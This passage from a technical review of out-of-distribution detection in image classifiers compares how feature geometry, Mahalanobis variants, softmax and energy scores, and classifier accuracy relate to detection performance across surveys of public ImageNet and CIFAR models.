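Even when OOD features do move away from the ID clusters, the movement may not affect every detector. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, explain why. Let $W$ be the final weight matrix, with one row per class. If a direction $v$ satisfies $Wv=0$, then

$$W(z+v)+b = Wz+b$$

If the final layer's weight matrix maps a vector $v$ to zero, adding $v$ to the features leaves every logit unchanged, however long $v$ is. Maximum softmax probability and energy depend only on the logits, so they don't change either, but distances between features can. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions like $v$. A Swin-T has fewer features than classes, so it may have none.

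Take an invented network with three features and two classes. Its logits are simply the first two features, and the class means are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). An ID image at the first class mean compares with three possible OOD images as follows:

| Quantity | ID image (3, 0, 0) | OOD, orthogonal (0, 0, 4) | OOD, mixed (3, 0, 4) | OOD, inside the cluster (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
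| Energy | −3.05 | −0.69 | −3.05 | −3.05 |
| Distance to nearest class mean, unit length | 0 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0 |
| NECO ratio | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Class scores respond to the orthogonal image because it has no component along either class mean. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves a related result for collapsed networks whose outputs scale with the features: a class is OOD, in the paper's geometric sense, exactly when the network's average output for it is uniform. Class scores miss the mixed image because it has as much of the first class's direction as a real member of that class does, and the last layer discards the large component that sets it apart.

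Peng and colleagues studied networks trained on long-tailed data, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Rare classes often had more within-class scatter in the discarded directions than common ones. They stress that this does not make class scores weak in general, and their CIFAR-10 results support this. On a network trained with the DARL method, a Mahalanobis detector on unit-length features averaged 88.72% AUROC, compared with 77.20% for energy. On a network trained with PATT and no auxiliary OOD images, energy did better, averaging 90.17% compared with 86.78% for the Mahalanobis detector.

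Complete collapse would create a separate problem for Mahalanobis distance, since $S_w$ would be zero and have no inverse. Peng and colleagues make it invertible by adding a small constant to every variance. In directions where the training features do not vary within classes, that constant alone determines how much a deviation counts.

### The "wrong questions" argument

The last image in the table has the same features as an ID image, so no detector that uses only these features can tell the two apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such overlap is to be expected. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its own classes, and features that distinguish those classes from everything else are rewarded only if they also help with that separation.

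To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. They then gave it photographs of dogs. The dog features landed almost entirely on the cat cluster, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. In the normal-score model, this corresponds to a gap $d$ of only about $0.09\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. Tightening the cat cluster would not help if the dog features contracted along with the cat features.

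Class scores depend on the same features, so overlap makes them fail too. They also have their own weakness, because they can reflect doubt about *which* class an image belongs to rather than whether it belongs to any. For example, an ImageNet photograph of several known objects is ID but can still produce an uncertain prediction. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data, class-score detectors reached an AUROC of only around 60% against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other ImageNet-21K classes.

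To estimate how much error comes from overlap between ID and OOD features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate them using the true labels, which no real detector has, and tested it on held-out images. They treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as irreducible. That is too strong as a mathematical claim, because a linear classifier would fail where a distance score succeeds if OOD features sat at the centre of a symmetric ring of ID clusters. In their scaling tests on ImageNet-OOD, however, the best of six ordinary detectors always did worse than the linear classifier.

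Much of the remaining error came from directions that do not help separate ID from OOD images. Keeping only the most useful principal components, chosen with access to the OOD images, raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The best directions therefore depend on the OOD set, and the geometry of the ID features alone is not enough to find them.

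As with the normalizing flow, describing the ID data more accurately does not guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct ID density ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks them by how far right they lie and gives 92%, the starting value in the normal-score table. Similarly, when Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Mahalanobis covariance with the identity matrix on real ResNet-50 features, the fit to ID data worsened and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

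### Replies to the argument

The network with three classes is an extreme case because it needs very few features to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. A network that separates 1,000 classes needs many more, and some of these will also distinguish unfamiliar objects. Pretraining on broader data can add others. Li and colleagues accept this reply in part, and their survey of 54 models supports it, but they object that progress is slow. Even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, the linear test left an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. In the same test, however, most of that network's OOD features were separable from the ID features.

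Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from familiarity with the test images. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned the classes that are supposed to be new to it. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for such networks while accuracy barely changed.

Detectors can also work without pretraining. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and used its maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 92.14% against house numbers and 85.07% against CIFAR-100, so features learned only to separate ten classes were quite useful for detection. Training on CIFAR-100 gave lower AUROCs, 77.30% against house numbers and 75.35% against CIFAR-10, even though the network had ten times as many classes to separate.

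## Surveys of public models: geometry against detection

Theory gives reasons why tight clusters might help detection and reasons why they might make no difference. To check, researchers can download dozens of trained ImageNet classifiers, measure the geometry of each feature space on ID images, run the same detector on every model and see which measurements correlate with good detection. Cook and colleagues did this for 80 classifiers with a normalizing flow, and Janiak and colleagues did it for 22 transformers with three versions of the Mahalanobis distance.

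### Eighty classifiers and one normalizing flow

The 80 classifiers come from torchvision, a public library of vision models, and all predict the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. For each one, Cook and colleagues measured uniformity and tolerance on ID images, trained a flow on the unit-length features and recorded the flow's AUROC with Textures as OOD data. Every flow had ten Glow blocks, each with two linear layers that keep the number of features unchanged, and trained for one epoch. Because the detector design and the OOD images were the same for every classifier, most of the differences in AUROC should come from the backbones.

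To summarise the results, they used the Pearson correlation. If $a_i$ is the tolerance of model $i$ and $b_i$ its AUROC, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

It reaches 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variance in AUROC that a straight line accounts for. The survey produced four values:

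| | AUROC on Textures | Accuracy on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Uniformity | −0.68 | 0.50 |

Models detected textures better when their classes were tighter and worse when their features were more widely spread. Tolerance alone accounts for 52% of the variance in AUROC and uniformity alone for 46%, but these shares may overlap, so they should not be added.

Some of this pattern could come from the shared component discussed earlier, because Cook and colleagues' formulas do not subtract the overall mean first.

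### Why compact features might help a flow

Cook and colleagues explain the result by saying that a flow is easier to fit to a compact cloud of features, and that such a cloud leaves more low-density space for OOD images to fall into.

The ease-of-fit explanation is hard to reconcile with other results in their paper. They compared three flow designs using a CIFAR-10 network. Residual flows are better density estimators than RealNVP, an older and simpler design, but with CIFAR-100 as OOD data the residual flow had an AUROC of 80.32%, compared with 86.33% for RealNVP. With house numbers as OOD data, the residual flow did better, at 96.89% compared with 92.13%. The flow also assigned rising likelihood to both ID and OOD images during training. If a compact feature space lets the flow fit ID data sooner, it could also let the flow fit OOD data sooner.

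The argument about empty space depends on where OOD features land, and they do not point in random directions. In Li and colleagues' three-class experiment, the dog photographs landed on the cat cluster, so more empty space elsewhere would not have revealed them. If OOD features did point in random directions, almost any classifier could detect them. The region within 60 degrees of a given direction covers a third of a circle and a quarter of an ordinary sphere, but less than one part in $10^{40}$ of a sphere in 768 dimensions. A thousand such regions, one per class, would still leave practically the whole sphere empty, so shrinking them would not improve detection.

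OOD features from Textures plausibly fall outside the clusters, because a close-up of a woven or striped surface often lacks the shapes that would place it in an object class. This is less plausible for images of an unfamiliar animal.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Uniformity is associated with higher accuracy but worse detection, so Cook and colleagues infer a trade-off between the two. They suggest that an ideal model would combine high uniformity, for accuracy, with high tolerance, for detection. The collapsed 1,000-class network showed that this combination is geometrically possible.

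It may still carry a cost. Cook and colleagues do not report how tolerance and uniformity correlate with each other, but the four values in the table restrict the answer. Correlations among three variables have to be mutually consistent, and here that confines the missing value $r_{TU}$ to between about −0.9 and 0. Whether uniformity still counts against detection among models of equal tolerance depends on the sign of

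$$r_{UA} - r_{TA}\,r_{TU} = -0.68 - 0.72\,r_{TU}$$

where $T$, $U$ and $A$ stand for tolerance, uniformity and AUROC. This is −0.68 when $r_{TU}$ is 0 and about −0.03 when it is −0.9, so it is negative over the whole range. At equal tolerance, the more uniform models in the survey tended to detect textures worse, though possibly only slightly.

Tolerance looks like the safer property to select for because its correlation with accuracy is practically zero. Torchvision models with tight classes should therefore be no less accurate, on average, than the others.

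### Textures compared with other OOD sets

All of these correlations are for Textures, which is the OOD set on which the flow performs best. Cook and colleagues tested two of the backbones in more detail, adding iNaturalist and two collections of scene photographs, SUN and Places, from which earlier researchers had removed classes that also occur in ImageNet. AUROC was as follows:

| Detector | Backbone | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
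|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | ResNet-50 | 98.20% | 81.75% | 78.61% | 72.46% |
| Normalizing flow | Swin-T | 92.94% | 92.15% | 81.96% | 77.02% |
| Energy | ResNet-50 | 86.80% | 90.62% | 86.57% | 83.96% |
| Energy | Swin-T | 78.05% | 85.13% | 73.34% | 70.60% |

With the flow, ResNet-50 is ahead of Swin-T by about 5 points on Textures but behind it by about 10 on iNaturalist, 3 on SUN and 5 on Places. A survey that ranked these two backbones by Textures would pick the one that does worse on the other three sets. ResNet-50 leads on Textures only when the features are rescaled to unit length. Without rescaling, Swin-T is slightly ahead (87.87% against 86.95%).

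The energy score performs better with ResNet-50 on all four sets, so it does not show this reversal. On that backbone it also beats the flow by 8 to 12 points on every set except Textures. Tolerance might therefore predict how well a flow separates surfaces from objects without predicting how well it finds unfamiliar plants or scenes. Two backbones are too few to settle this, but repeating the 80-model correlation with iNaturalist or Places as the OOD data would test it directly.

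### Twenty-two transformers and five OOD sets

The survey by Janiak and colleagues covers all five sets of the OpenOOD benchmark and exists in two versions. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) gives results for 22 models and lists a checkpoint for a 23rd, DINOv3, without results. The 2026 version has a new title and uses the 12 backbones mentioned earlier.

All 22 models are vision transformers, but their training differed. The ViT and DeiT3 models trained on labeled images. BEiTv2, MAE and EVA02 first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. Most then trained further on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21K or both.

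With the plain Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 averaged over the five sets ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%. With the relative distance the range was narrower, from 26.9% to 45.0%. Some examples:

| Backbone | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet-1k | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2 | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k only | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K only | 53.2% | 39.8% |
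| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K | 56.5% | 36.7% |

In Janiak and colleagues' averages, the relative distance has a lower FPR95 than the plain one on 15 of the 22 models and a higher one on seven, including DINOv2, where it is almost eight points worse. On the 12 backbones of the 2026 version, the two distances tie at an average of 37.2%. These results are more mixed than their statement that the relative distance consistently improves on the plain one.

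In the same results, a model's rank on Textures only partly predicts its rank on other datasets. For the plain distance, the ranking of the 22 models by FPR95 on Textures has a Spearman correlation ($\rho$, the Pearson correlation of the ranks) of only 0.49 with the ranking on NINCO and 0.38 with the ranking on iNaturalist. The NINCO and iNaturalist rankings correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.62. DeiT3-L, for example, comes 19th on Textures, wrongly accepting 44.3% of the images, but fourth on iNaturalist, with 5.4%. These results come from different models and a different detector than Cook and colleagues', but they are another reason not to generalize from Textures to all OOD images.

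### Three distances and the geometry behind them

Janiak and colleagues' third detector, the marginal Mahalanobis distance, uses the background term of the relative distance, $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$, alone as its score. It therefore ignores class labels and measures only how far an image lies from the training data as a whole.

They compared 17 measures of geometry with the performance of each distance. Seven describe the features directly, including local intrinsic dimension for four numbers of neighbours. The other ten describe a spectrum, such as its slope, entropy or effective rank, and apply equally to the overall covariance $C$, the within-class scatter $S_w$ and the between-class scatter $S_b$. The paper shows the individual correlations as charts without printing their values, once in Spearman form and once, in an appendix, in Pearson form. The two sets of charts show the same pattern:

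| Distance | Geometry that correlates with its performance |
|---|---|
| Relative | Spectrum of $S_w$, strongly, including its entropy and decay |
| Marginal | Spectra of $C$ and $S_b$ |
| Plain | Some of both, with only moderate correlations |

The formulas explain this pattern. For example, a direction that separates the classes might have a variance of 0.01 within classes and 0.99 between the class means. The plain distance multiplies a squared deviation along this direction by 1/0.01, or 100. The marginal distance uses the total variance, which is 1, so it multiplies the same squared deviation by 1. Subtracting the marginal term therefore changes little here, and the relative distance still depends mainly on the within-class variance.

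The two terms cancel where the class means coincide, leaving the part of the feature space where classes differ, weighted mostly by how little each class varies internally. This would explain why the shape of $S_w$ matters most for this detector. The marginal distance doesn't use separate class means, so its performance should depend on the overall feature distribution.

Janiak and colleagues say the result for the relative distance shows that compact, well-separated clusters are important. But entropy, like the slope, does not measure compactness in the ordinary sense, because it stays the same when every cluster widens by the same factor. The charts support the narrower conclusion that it matters how evenly the variation within classes is spread across directions.

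### Detection along single directions

A total score can hide which directions do the work. Janiak and colleagues therefore split the Mahalanobis distance into one term for each eigenvector $u_i$ of the covariance matrix, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and compared the average term for OOD and ID images:

$$D_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\!\left[\frac{(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c))^2}{\lambda_i}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\!\left[\frac{(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c))^2}{\lambda_i}\right]$$

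A large positive $D_i$ means that OOD images lie further out along direction $i$, on average, than ID images do.

A large separation of this kind does not guarantee good detection. A BEiTv2 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k had larger separations with all three distances than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but its FPR95 on NINCO was higher. It was 50.6% against 47.5% with the plain distance, and 45.6% against 33.9% with the relative distance.

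One likely reason is that $D_i$ compares averages and ignores the spread around them. Suppose ID features are normal along some direction, so their average term is 1 and 95% of ID images have a term below 3.84. If ten OOD images each have a term of 6, $D_i$ is 5, and a threshold of 3.84 detects all ten. If nine have a term of 1 and the tenth has a term of 101, $D_i$ is 10, but the threshold detects only one. The same problem arises in the normal-score model.

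Janiak and colleagues also recomputed FPR95 using only some of the directions. They added directions in order of decreasing variance in one series and increasing variance in another. Some models reached their best result with few directions, while others needed nearly all of them. The ViT trained on ImageNet-21K did best when the detector used only the half of the directions with the smallest variances.

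In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, by contrast, the useful signal lay in the directions of greatest variance. Keeping only those directions would help this network and harm the other. A single number that summarises the whole spectrum cannot show where in the spectrum the OOD images stand out.

With CLIP, the OOD images lay far from the ID data as a whole, so the marginal distance worked well. Detection with other models depended much more on features that distinguish the classes.

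Janiak and colleagues also tracked how the eigenvalues change when OOD images replace the training images. For each direction they computed

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\lambda_i^{\text{OOD}}-\lambda_i^{\text{train}}}{\lambda_i^{\text{train}}}$$

so a value of 0.5 means 50% more variance. The changes were larger for models trained on small datasets, which they interpret as a sign of brittle features. For detection, that reading needs care. If OOD features had exactly the same mean and covariance as ID features, the marginal distance would have the same average for both groups, so some change is useful. Computing $\Delta_i$ also takes OOD images, so nobody could use it to choose a model before meeting any.

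### Local dimension multiplied by slope

No single measure correlated more than moderately with the plain Mahalanobis distance, so Janiak and colleagues combined two of them. Their summary is the product of local intrinsic dimension and the magnitude of the within-class slope:

$$P = \text{LID}_k \cdot |s|$$

Both factors come from ID features alone. Across models, a lower product went with a lower FPR95, and hence with better detection. These are the only cross-model correlations the 2025 paper prints as numbers:

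| Distance | Spearman correlation of the product with FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 |
| Relative | 0.72 |
| Marginal | 0.74 |

For the plain distance, the ranking by product thus accounts for about 72% of the variance in the ranking by FPR95. That is a strong result for a measure computed without OOD images, but Janiak and colleagues chose this combination after examining many measures on the same kind of data, which tends to inflate a correlation.

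The sign of the correlation differs between versions. In slides for the 2026 paper, Janiak and colleagues give the correlation as about −0.85 but still state that a lower product means a lower FPR95. The slope $s$ is negative, and their plots show the signed product, which runs from about −0.13 to −0.07, so a less negative product is smaller in magnitude. The two correlations are consistent if the earlier one uses the magnitude and the later one uses the signed product.

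Model size may account for some of the relationship, because the same overall fall in variance gives a smaller $|s|$ when there are more features. A ViT-S has 384 features, a base-size ViT 768 and a ViT-L 1,024, so if they were otherwise alike, the product would rank larger models better. These three models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, had FPR95s of 51.0%, 35.7% and 25.3% with the plain distance, so their widths alone would be enough for the product to rank them correctly.

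### Does the explanation fit the rule?

Janiak and colleagues explain the product as a trade-off in which each property can compensate for a lack of the other. When the features vary in few directions locally, OOD images have little room to stand out, so the classes have to be very tight, which they equate with a steep slope. When the features vary in many directions, the extra directions alone push OOD images away, so the classes can be looser.

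According to this account, both a high local dimension and a steep slope are good for detection. The rule implies the opposite for both. Three invented models show the conflict:

| Model | Local intrinsic dimension | Slope magnitude | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.010 | 0.120 |
| B | 12 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| C | 8 | 0.010 | 0.080 |

The verbal account favours model A over B, which has as many local directions but a shallower slope, and over C, which has the same slope but fewer local directions. The rule, however, ranks A last because A has the highest product.

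The explanation is right that a high value of one factor can offset a low value of the other. For example, a model with a dimension of 12 and a slope of 0.005 has the same product, 0.06, as one with a dimension of 6 and a slope of 0.010. But this is true of any rule based on a product, whether high or low products are better. The correlation indicates that lower products go with better detection, whereas the explanation implies the opposite.

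In theory, a steep slope should make OOD images easier to detect if they deviate equally in all directions, because it concentrates the class variation in a few of them. For example, two clusters could each have a total variance of 5 across two directions, split into 2.5 and 2.5 in one cluster and 4.9 and 0.1 in the other. An OOD image that deviates from the class mean by 1 in each direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.8 from the round cluster and 10.2 from the elongated one.

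The 2026 version contains the beginnings of an explanation that runs the other way and fits the rule better. With $\delta = z-\mu_c$ for the deviation from the class mean, any Mahalanobis distance splits into a size and a stretch:

$$\mathrm{MD}_c(z) = \|\delta\|^2 \cdot W, \qquad W = \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

Janiak and colleagues associate the size with local dimension and the stretch $W$ with the slope. $W$ is 0.4 for every deviation in the round cluster above and ranges from 0.2 to 10 in the elongated one, depending on the direction. Janiak and colleagues treat the variance of the logarithm of the distance as a measure of instability. If a steep slope makes the scores of ID images more variable, a few of those images will receive very high scores. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images will then have to rise, and more OOD images will pass below it.

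This works only if real features depart from the normal distribution. For normal features with a shared covariance, the distance of an ID image from its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution whatever the slope, because large deviations then occur only in directions where $W$ is small. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, link the uneven performance of Mahalanobis detectors across models to strong variation in feature length, which violates the normal assumption. The cross-model correlations don't show whether that violation is worse in models with steep slopes.

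The rule may also apply only to comparisons between models. When Janiak and colleagues rescale the features of a single model, they look for a turning point of the product, which is not necessarily its lowest value.

### Tight clusters in two senses

Both surveys connect detection to how variation is distributed within classes, even though they have little else in common:

| | Cook and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues |
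|---|---|---|
| Models | 80 torchvision classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers | 22 transformers with varied pretraining |
| Detector | Normalizing flow on unit-length features | Plain, relative and marginal Mahalanobis |
| OOD images | Textures | Five sets, two of them near-OOD |
| Performance measure | AUROC | FPR95 |
| Geometry | Uniformity and tolerance | Local intrinsic dimension and spectra |

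Cook and colleagues' tolerance measures the size of the clusters, while the slope in Janiak and colleagues' product measures their shape. Two models can therefore have equal tolerance but very different slopes, so the two results should not be read as confirming a single finding that tight classes help.

Tolerance can also rise while Janiak and colleagues' product stays the same. Suppose the classes are already well separated, so that an image's 50 nearest neighbours all belong to its own class, and every feature then moves halfway towards its class mean. Total within-class variance falls to a quarter, and tolerance rises. Distances between neighbours all halve, so local intrinsic dimension does not change. The eigenvalues of $S_w$ all fall to a quarter, so the slope does not change either. By Cook and colleagues' correlations, the model should now be better at detecting textures, even though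 its rating by the product is the same as before.

Of Janiak and colleagues' 17 measures, the total variance of $S_w$ is the closest to tolerance, but it depends on the scale of the features, which differs between backbones. Comparing the two sets of measures directly would require computing both on the same models, with unit-length features and more than one OOD set.

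## Surveys of public models: accuracy against detection

If accuracy predicted detection well, someone choosing a model would hardly need to compute tolerance, spectra or local intrinsic dimension.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on the known classes were also better detectors. One might expect the opposite, because more accurate classifiers have been fitted more closely to those classes.

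### Vaze and colleagues' evidence

Vaze and colleagues began with small benchmarks that split one dataset into known and unknown classes. In one, a small convolutional network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then had to flag images of the other four. Across five benchmarks and three training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95.

Much of that correlation may reflect differences between datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to tell from unfamiliar digits. TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes of everyday objects, is hard on both tasks. Pooling such datasets can produce a high correlation even if, within each one, the more accurate networks are no better at detecting unknown classes.

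Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet test avoids this problem because all the models, which come from the VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet, ViT and MLP-Mixer families, classify the same 1,000 classes. For OOD data, they measured each ImageNet-21K class's distance from the ImageNet-1K classes in ImageNet's tree of concepts. They put 1,000 close classes into a "Hard" set, the source of SSB-hard, and 1,000 distant ones into an "Easy" set. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the Hard set and 0.63 on the Easy set, so accuracy accounted for about 77% and 40% of the variance in AUROC, respectively. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, but ResNets differ mainly in depth, so their size and accuracy rise together.

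Vaze and colleagues also changed the training of one small network on TinyImageNet and used the largest logit as the detector:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple cropping | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| The same with stronger image alterations | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| The same with learning-rate warmup and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
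| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC rose together, with a correlation of 0.93 across all settings tested, but not at a constant rate. The first change added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC. Warmup and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels instead of full certainty) together added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.8 of AUROC.

Earlier papers had compared specialised detection methods with a baseline AUROC of 57.7% on TinyImageNet, from networks trained for only 30 epochs. When Vaze and colleagues gave a leading specialised method, ARPL + CS, the same improved training as the baseline, the two differed by an average of 0.03 points across six benchmarks.

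### Why fewer errors might improve detection

Detectors such as maximum softmax probability (MSP) flag images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Some of these are in-distribution images, especially ones the classifier mislabels, so a detector wrongly flags fewer in-distribution images when the classifier makes fewer errors.

AUROC splits exactly along these lines. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $A_c$ the AUROC using only correctly classified ID images and $A_w$ the AUROC using only misclassified ones. A random ID image belongs to the first group with probability $a$, so

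$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_c + (1-a)\,A_w$$

Suppose a detector's AUROC against OOD images is 85% for correctly classified ID images ($A_c$) and 50% for misclassified ones ($A_w$). Raising the classifier's accuracy from 60% to 80% then raises the overall AUROC from 71% to 78%, even though the detector separates neither group from OOD images any better. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2024) suggested that accuracy and detection performance might be correlated because detectors mainly separate correctly classified ID images from OOD ones.

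This effect cannot fully explain the TinyImageNet series. If $A_c$ and $A_w$ are fixed, AUROC rises by at most one point for each point of accuracy, because $A_c$ and $A_w$ can differ by at most 100 points. Warmup and label smoothing raised AUROC by almost three points per point of accuracy, so they must also have raised $A_c$, $A_w$ or both.

Vaze and colleagues offer an argument from calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

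$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. With infinite data, a network that minimized this loss would therefore be perfectly calibrated. If networks with lower test error are closer to that ideal, their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of error, including errors caused by an unfamiliar class.

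They also offer an explanation based on feature length. Write a feature vector as $z = r\hat z$, where $r$ is its length. With only two classes and no bias, the loss for an image of class $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+e^{-rm}\right), \qquad m = (w_c - w_j)^\top \hat z$$

where $j$ is the other class. The margin $m$ is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. With a margin of 1, lengthening the vector from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05. With a margin of −1, it raises the loss from 1.31 to 3.05. Training thus favours long features for images the network classifies correctly and short ones for images it gets wrong.

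In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from known and unknown classes started with feature vectors of similar length, but the vectors for known classes grew much more during training. Vaze and colleagues infer that stronger classifiers place familiar images further from the origin and leave uncertain ones closer to it. They recommend using the largest logit instead of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) because softmax removes much of the information about vector length.

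Both explanations assume that OOD images resemble difficult ID images. Calibration concerns only ID data, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can still assign high confidence to an unfamiliar object. The three-class network that placed dogs on its cat cluster was 95% accurate. Li and colleagues found a similar failure in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It was 96.3% accurate on that task, but with MSP it wrongly accepted as ID 83% of the examples from QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with Wikipedia text.

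### 525 ImageNet classifiers

The largest survey of accuracy and detection is *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023). They tested 525 ImageNet-1k classifiers from the public libraries torchvision and timm, mainly using MSP as the detection score. They took the OOD images from ImageNet-21K, after removing classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k.

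A fixed collection of difficult images can be unfair to particular models. ImageNet-O, an earlier test set, contains images chosen because ResNet-50 failed to detect them, and all the other models in the survey did better on it than ResNet-50 did. Galil and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each model:

1. Run the model on 150 images from each OOD class and record its average confidence for that class.
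2. Sort the classes from lowest to highest confidence.
3. Take 11 groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, spaced evenly from the easiest to the hardest.
4. Measure AUROC for each group with 50 new images per class.

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with AUROC averaged over the 11 difficulty levels, and between 0.60 and 0.73 at each of the nine easier levels. No other factor that Galil and colleagues examined correlated as strongly. But among the most accurate 20% of models, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43.

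The drop does not necessarily mean that the relationship changes at high accuracy. Any correlation tends to shrink when the models differ less from one another. If $r$ is the correlation in the full set and $u$ is the standard deviation of accuracy in the subset divided by that in the full set, the same straight-line relationship with the same scatter gives

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

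For a normal distribution, the top 20% has a $u$ of about 0.47, which would reduce a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.37, within the observed range. This is only a rough check, because the formula is for Pearson correlations and real accuracies are not normally distributed. Whatever the cause, accuracy accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the AUROC ranking among the best models, which are the ones people usually choose from.

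Galil and colleagues also measured how well a model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its mistakes on ID images. The correlation with OOD detection was 0.4 to 0.5 over all models and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate 20%, where this measure predicted OOD detection better than accuracy did. This may be because accurate models make few mistakes, so the share of misclassified images matters less than whether confidence is lower on harder images. Like accuracy, the measure requires only labelled ID images.

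Because the tests are tailored to each model, two models with the same score at the same level may have failed on different classes. Most OOD classes appeared at every level of difficulty for at least one model, but a few were hard for almost all models. Viceroy butterflies, for instance, closely resemble monarchs, which are an ImageNet-1k class. Every model in the survey, however accurate on the known classes, labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

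The main correlation is also specific to MSP. Vaze and colleagues recommended replacing MSP with the largest logit, but doing so made detection worse for most models. It improved detection by 10.6% for ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer that was the best detector in the survey with every score tried.

### Wide scatter above 75% accuracy

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found a connection between accuracy and detection performance in small-scale tests of how wrong training labels affect detectors. As Krumpl and colleagues point out, those models had low to ordinary accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the connection holds for strong classifiers.

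The survey of 54 models by Li and colleagues covers a wider range, with nine types of architecture, from VGG and MobileNet to ConvNeXt and ViT, and six pretraining setups. Miller and colleagues (2021) had found that accuracy on ordinary test images has a strong linear relationship with accuracy on altered images of known classes, and Li and colleagues asked whether accuracy predicts detection in the same way. For each model, they plotted ImageNet accuracy against the AUROC of MSP, once with ImageNet-OOD and once with Textures.

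AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied much more between models of similar accuracy. Part of this variation comes from the jump already described for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the OOD images. Even the standard ResNet-50 is above 75%, so most classifiers someone would consider today are in the range where accuracy predicts AUROC least well.

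Li and colleagues also report the share of OOD images that MSP wrongly accepts for 14 models. These include three ResNets of increasing depth, whose accuracy rises in the same order:

| Model | FPR95, ImageNet-OOD | FPR95, Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |

The models rank as Vaze and colleagues' correlations within the ResNet family would predict, but the improvements are small. Even ResNet-50 accepted more than three quarters of the ImageNet-OOD images. Outside this family, larger models are not always better. For example, ConvNeXt V2-L accepted 55.1% of Textures images, compared with 53.0% for the smaller ConvNeXt V2-B.

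### Higher accuracy without better detection

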